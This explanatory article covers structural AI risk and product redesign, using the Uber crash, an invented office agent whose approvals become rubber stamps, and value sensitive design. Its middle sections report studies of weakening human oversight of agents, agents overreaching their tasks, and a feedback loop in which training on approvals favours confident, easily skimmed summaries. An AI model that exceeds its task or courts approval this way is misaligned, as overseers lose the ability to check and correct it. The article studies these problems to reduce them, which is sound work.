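# Redesigning AI systems to reduce structural risk

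## What structural AI risk is and why design is proposed as a remedy

Structural risk from artificial intelligence (AI) arises from how AI systems and their social, economic or political surroundings shape each other, rather than from a single accident or misuse. One example is a race between companies that hurries untested systems onto the market. Another is a profession slowly losing a skill because its members all hand the same task to the same software. The scholars who set out the idea in 2019 looked for remedies mainly in shared norms and institutions. Other researchers propose changing the products themselves, so that the everyday choices of many users and firms cause less harm in combination. It is an open question whether such a redesign can last in a market that favoured the original design.

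### Accidents, misuse and structure

The standard account of structural risk comes from *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019), a short essay by two AI governance researchers. Analysts had mostly sorted the dangers of AI into two groups. Misuse risk arises when people use AI unethically, most clearly when they intend harm, for example by faking a video to disrupt an election. Accident risk arises when systems behave in ways their makers did not intend, such as when a self-driving car misreads the road. Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected that both labels draw attention to the last step before the harm, so people look for remedies there too, such as punishing the culprit or making the engineer more careful.

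Their alternative starts by asking whether the harm would have been much less likely if one person or one firm had behaved better. If so, the accident or misuse view works well enough. In many situations, they argue, the level of risk would hardly change, because someone else under the same pressures would have done much the same. They compare this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set the snow moving.

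Their most instructive case for a designer is an early 2018 crash in which a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system, but investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash. Engineers had turned the brake off because they feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside competitors' cars, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly considering closing the self-driving unit. Zwetsloot and Dafoe grant that more or better engineers might have helped, but the career and market pressures would have remained.

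In the Uber case the surroundings shaped the AI system, but AI can also change its surroundings. If AI made it easier to find and destroy another state's nuclear forces, even a government with purely defensive aims might escalate early in a crisis for fear of losing its own. This could lead to a war in which no AI system took part. Zwetsloot and Dafoe leave open how plausible this is.

The Uber crash was also an accident in the ordinary sense, which caused some confusion about where structural risk begins. In *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, Clarke and Whittlestone answered that structure is primarily a perspective one can take on any risk, rather than a third category alongside accidents and misuse. Many accidents and misuses have structural causes, by which they mean incentives that push even competent and well-meaning people towards harmful actions. They count the Uber crash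 as partly an accident and machine-written misinformation as partly a misuse, although reputational rewards for publishing may have given misusers access to the language models. On this reading, it makes little sense to ask what share of AI risk is structural, but one can still ask how much incentives contributed to a particular harm and how much changing them would help.

Krueger (2023), in *Why I hate the “accident vs. misuse” AI x-risk dichotomy*, goes further and holds that the large majority of existential risk from AI is structural, "Like climate change". Krueger objects to the word "accident" because it excuses developers who should have known better. A commenter replied that "structural" can excuse them just as well, since it suggests that nobody in particular was at fault. The commenter has a point, because particular people switched off the Uber brake. A structural diagnosis explains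 why they were likely to do it, and why their replacements might have done it too, but they still made the decision. This matters for redesign because someone is always responsible for a design decision.

### Affordances

Tracing a structural harm back to a product requires a word for what the product makes easy. Designers use "affordance" to mean what a system makes possible, easy or hard for a particular user in a particular setting. The usual example is a door, where a thin vertical handle affords pulling and a flat plate affords pushing. Norman (2013), who brought the term into design, admits to pushing doors that he should pull and sees others do the same; people now call such confusing doors "Norman doors". Changing the handle solves the problem, while telling visitors to be more careful does little. An affordance depends on both the object and the actor (Gaver, 1991): a staircase that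 affords climbing to an adult does not afford it to a crawling infant.

Chatbots are a less visible example. A search engine traditionally returns a list of sources that the user has to compare, while a chatbot usually gives one fluent answer. In *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?*, Ghosh, Venkit and colleagues (2026) argue that this format makes an answer easy to accept and hard to contest. Other framings may exist, but the user has to suspect that they do and then find the wording that brings them out.

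When an AI system gives a single answer, that answer is a feature of the product, the ease of accepting it without comparison is an affordance, and what the user goes on to believe or do is the outcome. *Characterizing and modeling harms from interactions with design patterns in AI interfaces* (2024) distinguishes features, affordances and outcomes, and adopts a framework by the sociologist Jenny Davis that asks how, for whom and under what circumstances a technology affords an action, rather than whether it does. In Davis's terms, a technology may request, demand, encourage, allow, discourage or refuse an action. Most chatbots allow a user to ask for the opposing view, but few encourage it. An experienced user with time may ask anyway, while a hurried novice probably will not. A redesign can therefore change users' behaviour considerably without adding or removing any functions.

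Here, "affordance" means what a system offers people, unless stated otherwise. Writers on AI safety also use the word for the tools and access given to an AI system. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), for instance, apply it to the resources and opportunities through which the system can affect the world.

### How convenience adds up to harm

When a feature makes an action easier for millions of people, or for every firm in a market, their combined choices can cause a harm that none of them chose. *AI Ethics for Systemic Issues* (Schim van der Loeff, Bassi and colleagues, 2019) describes an example from medicine, in which reviewers worried about publishing a study because it indicated that antibiotics relieved the symptoms of a certain disease. The finding could help patients, but it could also increase antibiotic use, and therefore antibiotic resistance, without anyone behaving unethically.

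Suppose, using invented figures, that a million people use a feature that saves each of them effort worth $10, and that each person's use causes $20 of harm, spread evenly over the whole million. A user's share of the harm from their own use is two thousandths of a cent, so each person individually benefits from using the feature. But when everyone uses it, each person gains $10 and bears $20 of harm. Someone who abstains gives up the $10 and avoids almost none of the harm, which is why appeals to individual restraint achieve so little in such cases.

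Real harms rarely come with a price attached, but Ghosh and colleagues describe several that follow this pattern. They cite an experiment in which language models of different families and sizes, asked for a metaphor for time, all gave one of the same two answers. Either answer may suit a single writer, but when many writers rely on these models, the range of what people write and read narrows. A second case concerns how firms train staff. Beginners in law, journalism or software used to learn the work by drafting emails, summarising documents and writing first versions, tasks that employers can now give to a chatbot. Each employer saves money and may count on hiring experienced staff trained elsewhere, but if all employers do this, fewer people get the training.

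Kilian (2024), in *Beyond Accidents and Misuse*, adds that such effects can reinforce themselves. A system that learns from past choices shows people more of what they chose before, which narrows their next choices further. Kilian treats these feedback loops as a separate class of structural risk, alongside causes in the AI system and causes in its surroundings.

The size of these effects is much less certain than how they would work. Ghosh and colleagues rely on other researchers' studies, many of them on recent systems, and acknowledge that the long-term effects on thinking, social relations and expertise still need study. Their cases are best read as plausible mechanisms with some early evidence.

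### The proposal and the doubt

Design is proposed as a remedy because a designer who changes a feature changes the choice that all million users face, while one user who changes their habits barely changes the total. Safety engineers have long preferred this kind of intervention. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which applies lessons from industrial disasters to AI, argues that it is better to design a system so that a hazard does not exist than to control the hazard afterwards, and that AI research pays too little attention to such design.

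Designers can use three kinds of method. Value sensitive design brings the values of everyone affected by a technology, including people who never use it, into decisions about how it should work. Mediation analysis is a structured forecast, made while a product is still being designed, of how it will shape what its users perceive and do, an effect known as technological mediation. Friction is a deliberate delay, step or question that makes an action slower or more considered. *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (2026) groups most earlier friction designs by whether they elicit a contribution from the user, restrict access or reshape the system's output.

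Some researchers who work on structural risks doubt that design can do much to reduce them. Schim van der Loeff and colleagues hold that technical changes alone cannot solve these risks. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) leaves them out of scope, partly because a single technical solution to most of them is unlikely and partly because what counts as a solution may be a political question. Even Ghosh and colleagues, who want different products, expect only limited benefits from a better chatbot. A chatbot that offered several perspectives instead of a single answer would address harms at the interface, but not the effects of large-scale deployment on labour, the environment or the concentration of economic power. For those, they turn to policy and to changes in who owns the infrastructure. These are reasons to expect design to be only a partial remedy,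 though it may still be worth pursuing.

The more serious doubt is whether better designs would survive, since competition selected the present ones and may remove their replacements. Like a single user who abstains, a company that ships a slower or more demanding assistant bears the disadvantage of restraint, and if its customers move to a rival, the harm continues at nearly the old level. In the Uber case, for example, the safer design was already installed in the car, and engineers disabled it because of how the car would compare with others. Zwetsloot and Dafoe concluded that many significant risks from AI "cannot be addressed through unilateral action".

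According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, companies that invest heavily in safety may lose ground to rivals that put speed first, and companies have less reason to invest when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. Most structural harms fit that description. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study that gathered the judgments of 272 experts, one anonymous participant called competitive dynamics a major factor in chatbots that tell users what they want to hear. This is one person's opinion, not a measurement, but it links competitive pressure to a feature that a redesign might try to change.

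*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how catastrophic failures might unfold, says that reasonable competitive choices can produce a less safe result for everyone, but that liability, coordination and the benefits of reliable systems can change that result. For example, a brake may look like a handicap in a demonstration but an asset to a buyer who has to insure the car. Whether the pressures for or against safety are stronger depends on the product and its market, so a redesign team has to find out case by case.

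## Finding the product feature behind a structural harm

A team that wants to reduce a structural harm by redesign has to trace the harm back to something in a product that it can change. The work runs backwards from the damage:

1. Name the harm at the level of a population, such as all the firms in a trade or all the users of a service.
2. Name the repeated behaviour that adds up to the harm.
3. Find the feature that makes the behaviour easy.
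4. Find the pressure that favoured the feature, usually speed, cost or engagement (the time and attention that users give a product).

The team then asks whether the harm would fall if every product changed the feature, and whether it would fall if only one did. The answers indicate what sort of remedy to look for.

### The office agent, an invented example

An agent is an AI system that uses tools to carry out multi-step tasks with little human direction. Suppose many firms buy an office agent that prepares payments to suppliers and messages to customers. An employee must approve each payment or message before it leaves the firm. The approval screen shows the payee and the amount, or the first lines of the message, beside a large "approve" button. The invoice and the agent's reasons are two clicks away.

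At one firm the agent prepares 200 items a day for staff to approve. Checking an item properly takes two minutes, so checking all of them takes six hours and forty minutes. Approving at a glance takes five seconds an item, or about 17 minutes a day. A firm that approves items at a glance works faster and needs fewer employees than one that checks them properly, and its rivals notice. Over a few years, staff at most of these firms stop making the decisions themselves, though they still sign for them.

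The firms and figures are invented, but similar products exist. Bacudo (2026), in *Payouts.com launches AI agents for finance operations*, describes software that matches invoices to purchase orders, makes payouts and prepares letters to vendors. The software requires human input when a decision falls outside preset limits, so it may involve people less than the invented agent does.

### From the harm to the pressure

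An employee who approves a fraudulent invoice causes an accident at one firm, but to describe a structural harm, the team has to look at all the firms together. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) distinguishes harms that are the sum of many individual losses from collective harms, in which a social or institutional function breaks down. The office agent could cause the first kind through wrong payments at thousands of firms. It could also cause the second as people stop taking part in decisions, until few of them understand why payments are made or could step in if the agents went wrong.

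*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) argues that if this kind of displacement is repeated across most of society, people could lose influence over their own institutions, even if AI improves only in small steps and no system seeks power. That argument is about the future, so a redesign team needs something it can measure now, such as the share of last month's payments that somebody at the firm can explain.

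The team should be able to count the behaviour, which in this case is approving without reading. A high approval rate is weak evidence of it, because most requests may deserve approval. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of the company's programming agent approve 97% of its permission prompts. To find out how carefully people read them, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. About 17% refused when it appeared early in a session, and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. The testers had no projects of their own at stake, which may have made them careless, and Anthropic was arguing for replacing the prompts, but neither point readily explains why people did worse later in a session.

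Finding the feature means asking what in the product makes careless approval easier than careful approval. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging users' files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, users had switched on a mode that allows every action, since the alternative was to answer hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. The number of requests and the lack of information in them may therefore both be causes, although damage reports can't show how often the same features did no harm.

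A comparison within one product also suggests that the form of a request affects how closely people check it. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents, but only 3% of individual permission requests. Plans may simply contain more to object to, but people who click through commands still seem willing to scrutinise some requests. In the office agent, the likely problem is a screen that allows inspection but encourages approval.

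The last step is to find the pressure, which may act on the user, the buyer or the vendor. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. One interviewee described having three hours to deliver a piece of work, reading none of the agent's code and shipping it once it passed a test. In the survey, 42.1% said they sometimes cut back or skip their review of an agent's reasoning because of time, fatigue or too much information. The respondents were volunteers reporting their own behavior, so the percentage may not hold for the whole profession.

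Buyers feel pressure from their competitors to rely on AI. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) predicts that firms that refuse will fall behind, and that people will gradually lose control through small decisions that each save time or money. Vendors respond by promoting speed. Anthropic reports that business customers who use auto mode, an automatic check that replaces most approval prompts, ship about 25% more code changes. In *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, Gomes and McPeak make a similar case for Cursor, a rival coding tool. They argue that productive agents should not stop too often for permission, and that people who see too many prompts stop reading them anyway. If the office worker is under pressure because a manager allows 20 minutes for 200 payments, a clearer screen will not help much.

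### Where the feature sits in the causal chain

A feature can start a harm, result from an older pressure or help to keep a harm going. Clarke and Whittlestone had separated AI risks with structural causes from other risks that AI helps to bring about. Kilian takes a similar approach but uses three categories:

- Antecedent structural causes are conditions in the surroundings that come before the immediate hazard. One example is the incentive for businesses and governments to hand complex decisions to AI.
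- Antecedent AI system causes begin with the technology. Kilian's main example is the algorithms that select content on social media, which many people believe shift users' preferences towards more extreme material.
- Deleterious feedback loops are cycles in which an effect strengthens its own cause. Companies racing to deploy AI, for instance, may prompt states to invest more, which then intensifies the race between companies.

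The office agent example fits all three categories. Price competition between the firms is a structural cause that existed before anyone bought the agent, and the approval screen is a cause in the AI system. A loop forms if quick approvals lead vendors to build products that invite even quicker ones. Kilian concedes that deciding which cause came first is something of a chicken-and-egg problem. For a redesign, it matters more whether the pressure would bring the feature back after a designer removed it. Reconnecting the Uber car's brake, for example, would not have removed the pressure to switch it off again.

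*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes a feedback loop that could weaken human oversight of AI agents. Someone who oversees an agent has to follow a fast stream of plans, tool calls and outputs while doing their own work. Over time they tire and get less practice at the underlying task, so they become worse at noticing errors. The more a machine does, the less ready its operator is to take over, which Bainbridge (1983) called an irony of automation. A tired reviewer may accept a fluent explanation that an alert reviewer would have questioned. If the developer treats that approval as a sign of success, training can favour confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to skim, which makes it even easier for the next reviewer to approve the agent's work.

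Mitchell and colleagues call this loop "potential", and the evidence is better for its effect on people than for its effect on training. They cite studies that link long use of automation to reduced skill and vigilance. They infer the effect on training from the facts that developers commonly train models on human feedback and that users tend to prefer models that flatter them. Developers can cause this result unintentionally by measuring approval when they want well-checked action.

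One objection is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search user only has to judge a document, whereas an agent's overseer has to authorise steps in a plan that is already running. But users do seem to adapt somewhat. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that experienced Claude Code users approve everything automatically in over 40% of sessions, compared with about 20% for new users, but also interrupt the agent somewhat more often. They may have stopped checking each step and started watching for trouble. If so, counting only their approvals would make them look inattentive.

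A loop can also run without any training on approvals. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (Pilditch, 2024) describes one in organisations that use language models for hard problems such as policy and strategy. Mistakes on such problems are difficult to detect, so people trust the model more than they should, have less reason to oversee it and use it more widely. If the office agent spreads this way, ending training on approvals will not stop it. The vendor would need to change whatever hides the agent's mistakes.

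### Would the harm fall if every product changed, or only one?

Zwetsloot and Dafoe proposed testing whether a change by one person or firm would reduce the risk, and this test also works for products. A redesign is unilateral if only one firm makes it, and industry-wide if all competing firms make it, by agreement or under a rule.

| Does the harm fall if every product changes? | Does it fall if only one changes? | Remedy to consider |
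|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Unilateral redesign, which others may copy |
| Yes | No | Industry-wide redesign |
| No | No | A different feature, or a remedy outside product design |
| No | Yes | Greater variety among products |

A firm can usually make progress alone when the harm stays with its own customers. For example, a vendor worried about wrong payments can show the invoice on the approval screen, which protects the firms that use its agent whatever other vendors do.

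One vendor can do much less about people dropping out of decisions across the economy. Suppose ten vendors share the market equally and a better screen would keep people fully involved. If one vendor adopts it and keeps its customers, the harm falls by about a tenth, but if those customers leave for faster products, the harm hardly falls at all. Mitchell and colleagues mention early evidence that users may dislike systems that reduce their overreliance, so the vendor could well lose customers. A team can examine this risk more closely by modeling what each firm gains and loses.

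The last row of the table fits harms that come from sameness, though it looks paradoxical. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* warns of a monoculture, in which critical infrastructure depends so widely on one model that a single failure spreads everywhere. If every office agent used the same fraud check, one vendor switching to a different check would give the economy some protection. But if all the other vendors followed, they would share a weakness again, so a rule imposing one design on everybody would be a mistake here.

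### When product design is a weak lever

Suppose two rival states use warning software that leaves their leaders less and less time to decide in a crisis. The harm is a war that neither side wanted, and the behaviour is acting on a warning before anyone has confirmed it. The time available depends largely on how fast the other side could strike. A designer who blames a display that recommends a response within seconds might propose a compulsory pause, but the pause would not delay a strike. A state that adopted the pause alone would feel more exposed. If both adopted it, each would have to trust the other not to remove it secretly when a crisis began.

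Zwetsloot and Dafoe give an older example of the same pressure. Before the First World War, interlocking European railway schedules required states to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. On one prominent interpretation, which historians still debate, this helped cause a war that arose largely from defensive decisions. They also quote Bob Work, a policymaker who expected the United States to take up autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did so and gained an advantage by "operating at machine speed". *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) adds that a state that fails to adopt superior AI may look irresponsible from a national security perspective.

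Office software vendors also face competitive pressure, but a legislature can bind all the vendors in its market at once. States have no comparable authority above them, so the main remedy for shrinking decision times is an agreement that each side can verify. Design can at most help carry out that agreement, for example by making a pause easier to inspect.

### Signs of a wrong diagnosis

If the harm persists after the feature changes, the diagnosis was probably wrong. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) tested a plausible redesign in which users write rules in advance for what an agent may do, instead of approving every action. Participants supervised a simulated day of agent actions, some of which went beyond the agent's task. In the first randomised sample of 94 people, the written policies blocked 25 percentage points less of this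 overreach than approval of each action did. Only 16 of those people used policies, and the confidence interval runs from about 10 to 40 points, but even the low end favours approving each action. The agent still completed nearly all its required actions, so a team that tracked only completed work would have missed the problem.

When prompted about overreaching actions, participants in the policy group approved 67% of them, compared with 40% in the group asked to approve each action. The comparison is loose because the policies had already determined which actions needed a prompt. Still, it doesn't suggest that people judge requests better when they receive fewer.

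Observing how people behave after a redesign helps to locate the error. Suppose the office agent's vendor moves the invoice onto the approval screen. If staff still approve in five seconds, the missing invoice was probably not what kept them from reading, and the deadline is a more likely cause. If staff now read carefully but people are still involved in fewer and fewer decisions, the harm has another cause, perhaps that firms have raised the sum below which the agent pays without asking. The number of approvals would not distinguish these cases, and Salerno and colleagues caution that repeated approval may reflect fatigue and delivery pressure rather than preference.

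A redesign can also reduce one harm while worsening another. In Anthropic's test, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, while human testers had caught 13.6% of them. This is a large improvement for preventing destructive commands, but it works against keeping people involved in decisions, because software now approves most actions. A team can't use the test result to decide which of these goals should matter more.

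## Deciding what the redesign should protect: value sensitive design

Once a team has traced a harm to a feature, it has to decide what the new version should protect, and for whom. Value sensitive design is a method for making this decision while engineers can still change the product. Batya Friedman and colleagues at the University of Washington began developing it in the mid-1990s. They define a value as something people consider important in their lives, and they focus on ethical values such as privacy, fairness and accountability. The method suits structural risk because it covers people who never use the product.

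### Three investigations, repeated

Friedman, Kahn and Borning (2003), in *Value Sensitive Design*, divide the work into three investigations:

- In the conceptual investigation, the team works out whom the system affects, which values are at stake and what it means by each of them.
- In the empirical investigation, it studies those people through interviews, surveys, observation or experiments, and later checks whether the new design has helped them.
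- In the technical investigation, it examines how existing technology supports or hinders the values, and then builds something that supports them better.

Teams can start with any of the investigations, and they repeat them because each one can change the results of the others. In an early project on browser cookies, the small files that websites store on a visitor's computer, for example, researchers began by breaking the concept of informed consent into five conditions: people must receive the relevant information, understand it, act voluntarily, be competent to decide and have a clear chance to accept or refuse. They used these conditions to examine five years of Netscape Navigator and Internet Explorer. Even in 1999, both browsers accepted all cookies by default without telling the user.

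Next they redesigned Mozilla, the open-source version of Netscape, so that a sidebar listed each new cookie, which users could click for details. Tests during development led them to add a sixth condition, minimal distraction, because people who face too many requests for consent may start to accept or refuse without thinking. The same problem in people who supervise AI agents is called approval fatigue.

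The cookie project is stronger evidence that a team can carry out the method than that the method improves products. Friedman, Harbers and colleagues (2021), in *Eight grand challenges for value sensitive design from the 2016 Lorentz workshop*, acknowledge that early evaluation consisted of demonstrations like this one. They want researchers to collect failed projects as well as successful ones.

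### Whom the office agent affects

Direct stakeholders interact with a system, while indirect stakeholders feel its effects without using it. For the invented office agent, whose users approve payments and messages at a glance, a first list might look like this:

| Group | Stakeholder type | What they could gain or lose |
|---|---|---|
| Clerks who approve items | Direct | Less tedious work, but blame for errors they had no time to find |
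| Finance managers | Direct | Lower costs, but less knowledge of where the money goes |
| Customers who receive messages | Borderline | Faster replies, but perhaps nobody who knows their case |
| Suppliers | Indirect | Prompt payment, but perhaps nobody who can explain a rejected invoice |
| Trainees and job seekers | Indirect | Fewer chances to learn the work |
| Staff at rival firms | Indirect | Pressure to approve just as quickly |

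Customers are a borderline case because the definition of a direct stakeholder has changed. Under the 2003 account, direct stakeholders include people who deal with a system's output, which would cover a customer who reads the agent's messages. *A Survey of Value Sensitive Design Methods* (Friedman, Hendry and Borning, 2017) limits the term to people who interact with the technology itself. Consulting customers matters more than deciding which category they belong to.

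Staff at rival firms belong on this list because the harm spreads through competition, though most analyses of a single product would leave them out. A team that omits them analyses only the part of the problem that its own customers can see. Such a list could grow without end. The 2017 survey suggests naming as many indirect groups as possible, then giving priority to those the system affects strongly and to large groups it affects somewhat. Structural harms often affect each member of a large group only slightly, so a team that looks only for severe individual harm may overlook the people it most needs to hear from.

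Indirect stakeholders can see a product differently from its users. In a study Friedman and colleagues described in 2003, a large screen gave office workers a live view of a public plaza. The researchers also surveyed 750 people walking through the plaza and interviewed 30. In the preliminary results, people in the plaza worried more than people in the office about where the images might appear, and more women than men were concerned about their privacy. Interviewing only the office workers would have understated how contentious the screen was.

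People may find it hard to judge a harm that would take years to build up. To help with this, the 2017 survey describes value scenarios, which are short stories about widespread, long-term use of a technology. One imagines a phone app that lets parents secretly read a teenager's messages. A father finds the idea appalling until a colleague tells him that any parent without such an app is negligent, and he installs it. The story shows how one family's choice puts pressure on the next. Testing the app with a single family would not reveal this. A similar story about the office agent might follow a bookkeeper who reads every invoice while the firms around hers cut their staff.

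### From a value to a test

Two values are in tension when designing for one makes the other harder to achieve, as with efficiency and accountability in the office agent. The 2003 paper defines accountability as being able to trace an action to a particular person or institution. The existing agent already meets this definition because every payment carries an employee's approval, even if the employee never opened the invoice. The team therefore needs its own working definition, for example that a firm is accountable for a payment when one of its employees can explain why the firm made it.

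That is still too general to test. *Mapping value sensitive design onto AI for social good principles* (Umbrello and van de Poel, 2021) describes a hierarchy that goes from values to norms to design requirements. Here the norm could be that people who approve risky payments must understand them. The requirement, with invented figures, could be that approvers can explain at least 18 of the previous day's 20 riskiest payments without consulting the agent, and that reviewing all 200 items takes less than an hour.

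In theory, this is achievable. Twenty careful checks of two minutes each take 40 minutes, and 180 glances of five seconds each take 15, for a total of 55 minutes. The vendor would have to pick the 20 by fixed rules, such as flagging any new payee or changed bank details, because otherwise the agent would decide which ones people check carefully.

The tension remains, because nobody properly reads the other 180 items, and they may well include a small supplier's invoice that the agent wrongly rejected. Interviews with suppliers might therefore lead to another requirement, that a supplier can reach an employee within one working day who can explain and reverse a rejection. It would be easier to require only that the screen displays the invoice, but the vendor could meet that requirement without anybody reading the invoice.

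Part of the solution may also lie outside the software. The 2017 survey describes a large software company that wanted its employees to share knowledge in a common database without harming their privacy or reputation. The design team combined technical features, such as anonymous posts, with management rules on whether contributions would count in annual performance reviews. Similarly, if the office agent's vendor builds a better screen, it will still depend on its customers to give their clerks an hour to use it.

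When several designs remain, a team can narrow them down with value dams and flows. The team removes value dams, which are options that even a small share of stakeholders strongly oppose, and gives priority to value flows, which are options that many stakeholders favour. Researchers have set the threshold for a dam at roughly 7% to 10% of stakeholders, although Friedman and colleagues say the right figure is an open question.

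Suppose the vendor shows three ideas to 100 stakeholders. Twelve strongly oppose a compulsory two-minute wait before each approval, nine strongly oppose a ranking of clerks by the errors they miss, and one strongly opposes showing the invoice beside the button, which 70 people like. Showing the invoice is a flow and the wait is a dam. The ranking is a dam if the threshold is 7%, but not if it is 10%. If the sample included only ten clerks and all nine people who opposed the ranking were clerks, the 9% figure would hide the opposition of 90% of the clerks, so the team should also count each group separately.

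A dam also gives a small minority a veto, and whether that is desirable depends on who holds it. Researchers have used dams to rule out security measures for heart implants that patients found objectionable, and those patients would have had to live with the device. The twelve people who oppose the compulsory wait might instead be managers who profit from quick approvals. In a structural problem, some stakeholders usually benefit from the feature that causes the harm, so a team that applies the rule mechanically may let them block every effective remedy.

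### Systems that go on learning

The office agent may meet a requirement at launch but fail it later if the agent changes. Umbrello and van de Poel illustrate this with an imaginary tax department that trains a neural network to select tax returns for a fraud check. To prevent bias, the designers exclude ethnicity and also postcodes, which can stand in for ethnicity. The network may still become biased through what it learns, without anyone intending it or being able to see the bias by inspecting the network.

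They propose three changes to the method. The first is to add principles specific to AI as norms between the general values and the detailed requirements. Examples are releasing a system in stages and tailoring explanations to the person receiving them. The second is to distinguish values a design must respect from values it should actively promote, which they draw from the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals. The third is to continue the process for as long as the system is in use, so the team can watch for unintended effects and redesign when necessary.

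For the office agent, the third change matters most. If training on approvals makes the agent's summaries easier to skim, the clerks may become less able to explain payments even though the screen hasn't changed. The vendor would therefore have to repeat the test after every model update. The distinction between respecting and promoting is also useful, because the team can treat accountability as a limit and save as much time as possible within it. The Sustainable Development Goals are probably too broad to help anyone choose between two approval screens.

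Redesign raises a further difficulty because people already depend on the product. Pozzi and Tacq (2024), in *From design intentions to critical practice*, point out that value sensitive design is meant to begin at the start of a project, but many technologies grow out of older ones and have no clear beginning. They discuss software that predicts a patient's risk of opioid misuse, which developed from simpler record-keeping systems. A doctor may trust its score over the patient's own account. Pozzi and Tacq favour adding a step called reflexivity, in which the team asks whether a system in use still serves the intended values and whether those were the right ones. The cookie project also started from existing browsers, so this step changes the method's emphasis more than its substance.

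### Choosing between values

Designers may favour some values before they have consulted anyone. In *How Designers Envision Value-Oriented AI Design Concepts with Generative AI*, Sinlapanuntakul, Dangol and colleagues (2026) gave 18 designers a list of ten values, including accountability, privacy, sustainability and efficiency. Each designer chose one and spent 20 minutes sketching an AI product around it with generative AI tools. Most chose efficiency, and those who did tended to settle on an idea quickly. Sixteen of the 18 struggled to turn their value into something concrete. They were better at recognising possible harms than at describing what fulfilling a value would look like, which suggests that a team may do well to start from possible harms.

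Sinlapanuntakul and colleagues think that the tools encouraged the preference for efficiency, because such tools most readily suggest efficient workflows. The designers' jobs are another possible explanation, since one designer mentioned the fast-paced deadlines at her studio. Company profit was not on the list, so the study can't show how designers would rank it against the other values. A redesign team should still list it. If profit will influence the decision anyway, listing it at least lets others see what the company gave up, or refused to give up, for it.

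A prepared list can also omit what matters most to the people concerned. For *Value-Sensitive AI for Prayer*, Kwon, Yoo and colleagues (2026) had eight Korean Christians keep a diary of their prayers for two weeks and then showed 21 people four ideas for AI prayer assistants. Participants most valued authenticity, a sense of real connection with the divine, and many felt that the mere presence of AI reduced it. Kwon and colleagues conclude that leaving AI out can be a legitimate design choice. For the office agent, this might mean that trainees prepare some payments without it.

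None of this shows a team which value should take priority. The philosopher Manders-Huits objected in 2011 that the method lacks an ethical theory for making such choices. *Capability Sensitive Design for Health and Wellbeing Technologies*, which draws partly on her critique, explains that teams treat stakeholders' values as a guide without asking whether stakeholders ought to hold them, and so have no justification for trading one value against another. If everyone in a survey prefers one-click approval, the team has learned what they prefer, but not whether it is acceptable for a firm to pay out money on decisions that nobody has examined.

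Friedman and her co-author David Hendry avoid committing the method to one theory because moral discourse is "rife with disagreement", according to *Toward a Clearer Process for Value Sensitive Artificial Intelligence*. Instead, they offer a list of common values as a starting point. Others have added a theory for a particular field. *Parity and the Resolution of Value Conflicts in Design* describes van Wynsberghe's version for healthcare robots, which rests on four elements of good care: attentiveness, responsibility, competence and responsiveness.

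Such a theory may work in a hospital, where people broadly agree on what good care is, but there is no similar agreement about the office agent. A utilitarian would weigh the time saved against the harm, while someone who thinks in terms of rights might hold that a supplier is owed an explanation whatever the consequences. People would then have the same disagreement, in more abstract terms, when choosing a theory. Manders-Huits's objection still has force, because a team without a stated principle may simply follow its own preferences or those of the most powerful group. Friedman and colleagues also recognised this danger in 2021.

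A more modest answer is to record which principle decided the matter and who chose it. The developers of UrbanSim, a program that simulates how cities grow, personally leaned towards protecting the environment, but their project was committed to treating environmental and economic concerns even-handedly. They separated their own values from the project's and regularly reviewed the design to check that the program remained balanced. This separation gave critics a specific decision to challenge, although it did not prove that even-handedness was right.

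### Power at the core and the periphery

Even a well-justified choice has no effect if the team can't carry it out. Friedman and Hendry conceded in 2019 that how best to account for power within the method "remains an open question". Much of the literature assumes that designers can act on their conclusions. *Ethics and Values in Design*, a review of this literature, found that none of the approaches and only one of the critiques assumed designers have little agency.

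Jacobs, Kurtz and colleagues (2021), in *Value Sensitive Design and power in socio-technical ecosystems*, examined what happens when a product depends on technology that other people control. By power they mean the ability to get a design decision made even against resistance. They compared phone platforms, where one company makes the rules, with blockchains, shared transaction records that no single company runs, and identified four factors:

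- **Decentralisation.** The owner of a centralised platform can impose its understanding of a value on everyone. In a decentralised system many groups have to agree, which can end in deadlock or a split. After a theft of about $55 million on the Ethereum blockchain, its core developers issued an update that reversed the transactions. A minority of the operators who validate transactions refused to install it and carried on with a separate version.
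- **Core or periphery.** Decisions about the core of a system affect more groups and cause more conflict. Developers at the periphery, such as those who make apps, deal with fewer people but must work within limits set at the core.
- **Timing.** Some power works in advance, as when a programming interface makes a design impossible. Other power works afterwards, as when an app store rejects a finished product.
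- **Phase of the method.** Power can influence how people define a value, how much weight they give it, how they build it into a product and how they judge the result.

The difference between core and periphery affects a redesign team most directly. Platform owners control the programming interfaces, toolkits, guidelines and approval procedures that outside developers depend on. Apple, for example, once let iPhone apps read the hardware addresses of devices the phone was connected to. Some apps looked these addresses up in public databases to work out a user's location without permission. Apple blocked access in 2017, which stopped the abuse but also disabled apps that needed the addresses to provide network services. Their developers had no chance to devise a version that protected privacy and still worked.

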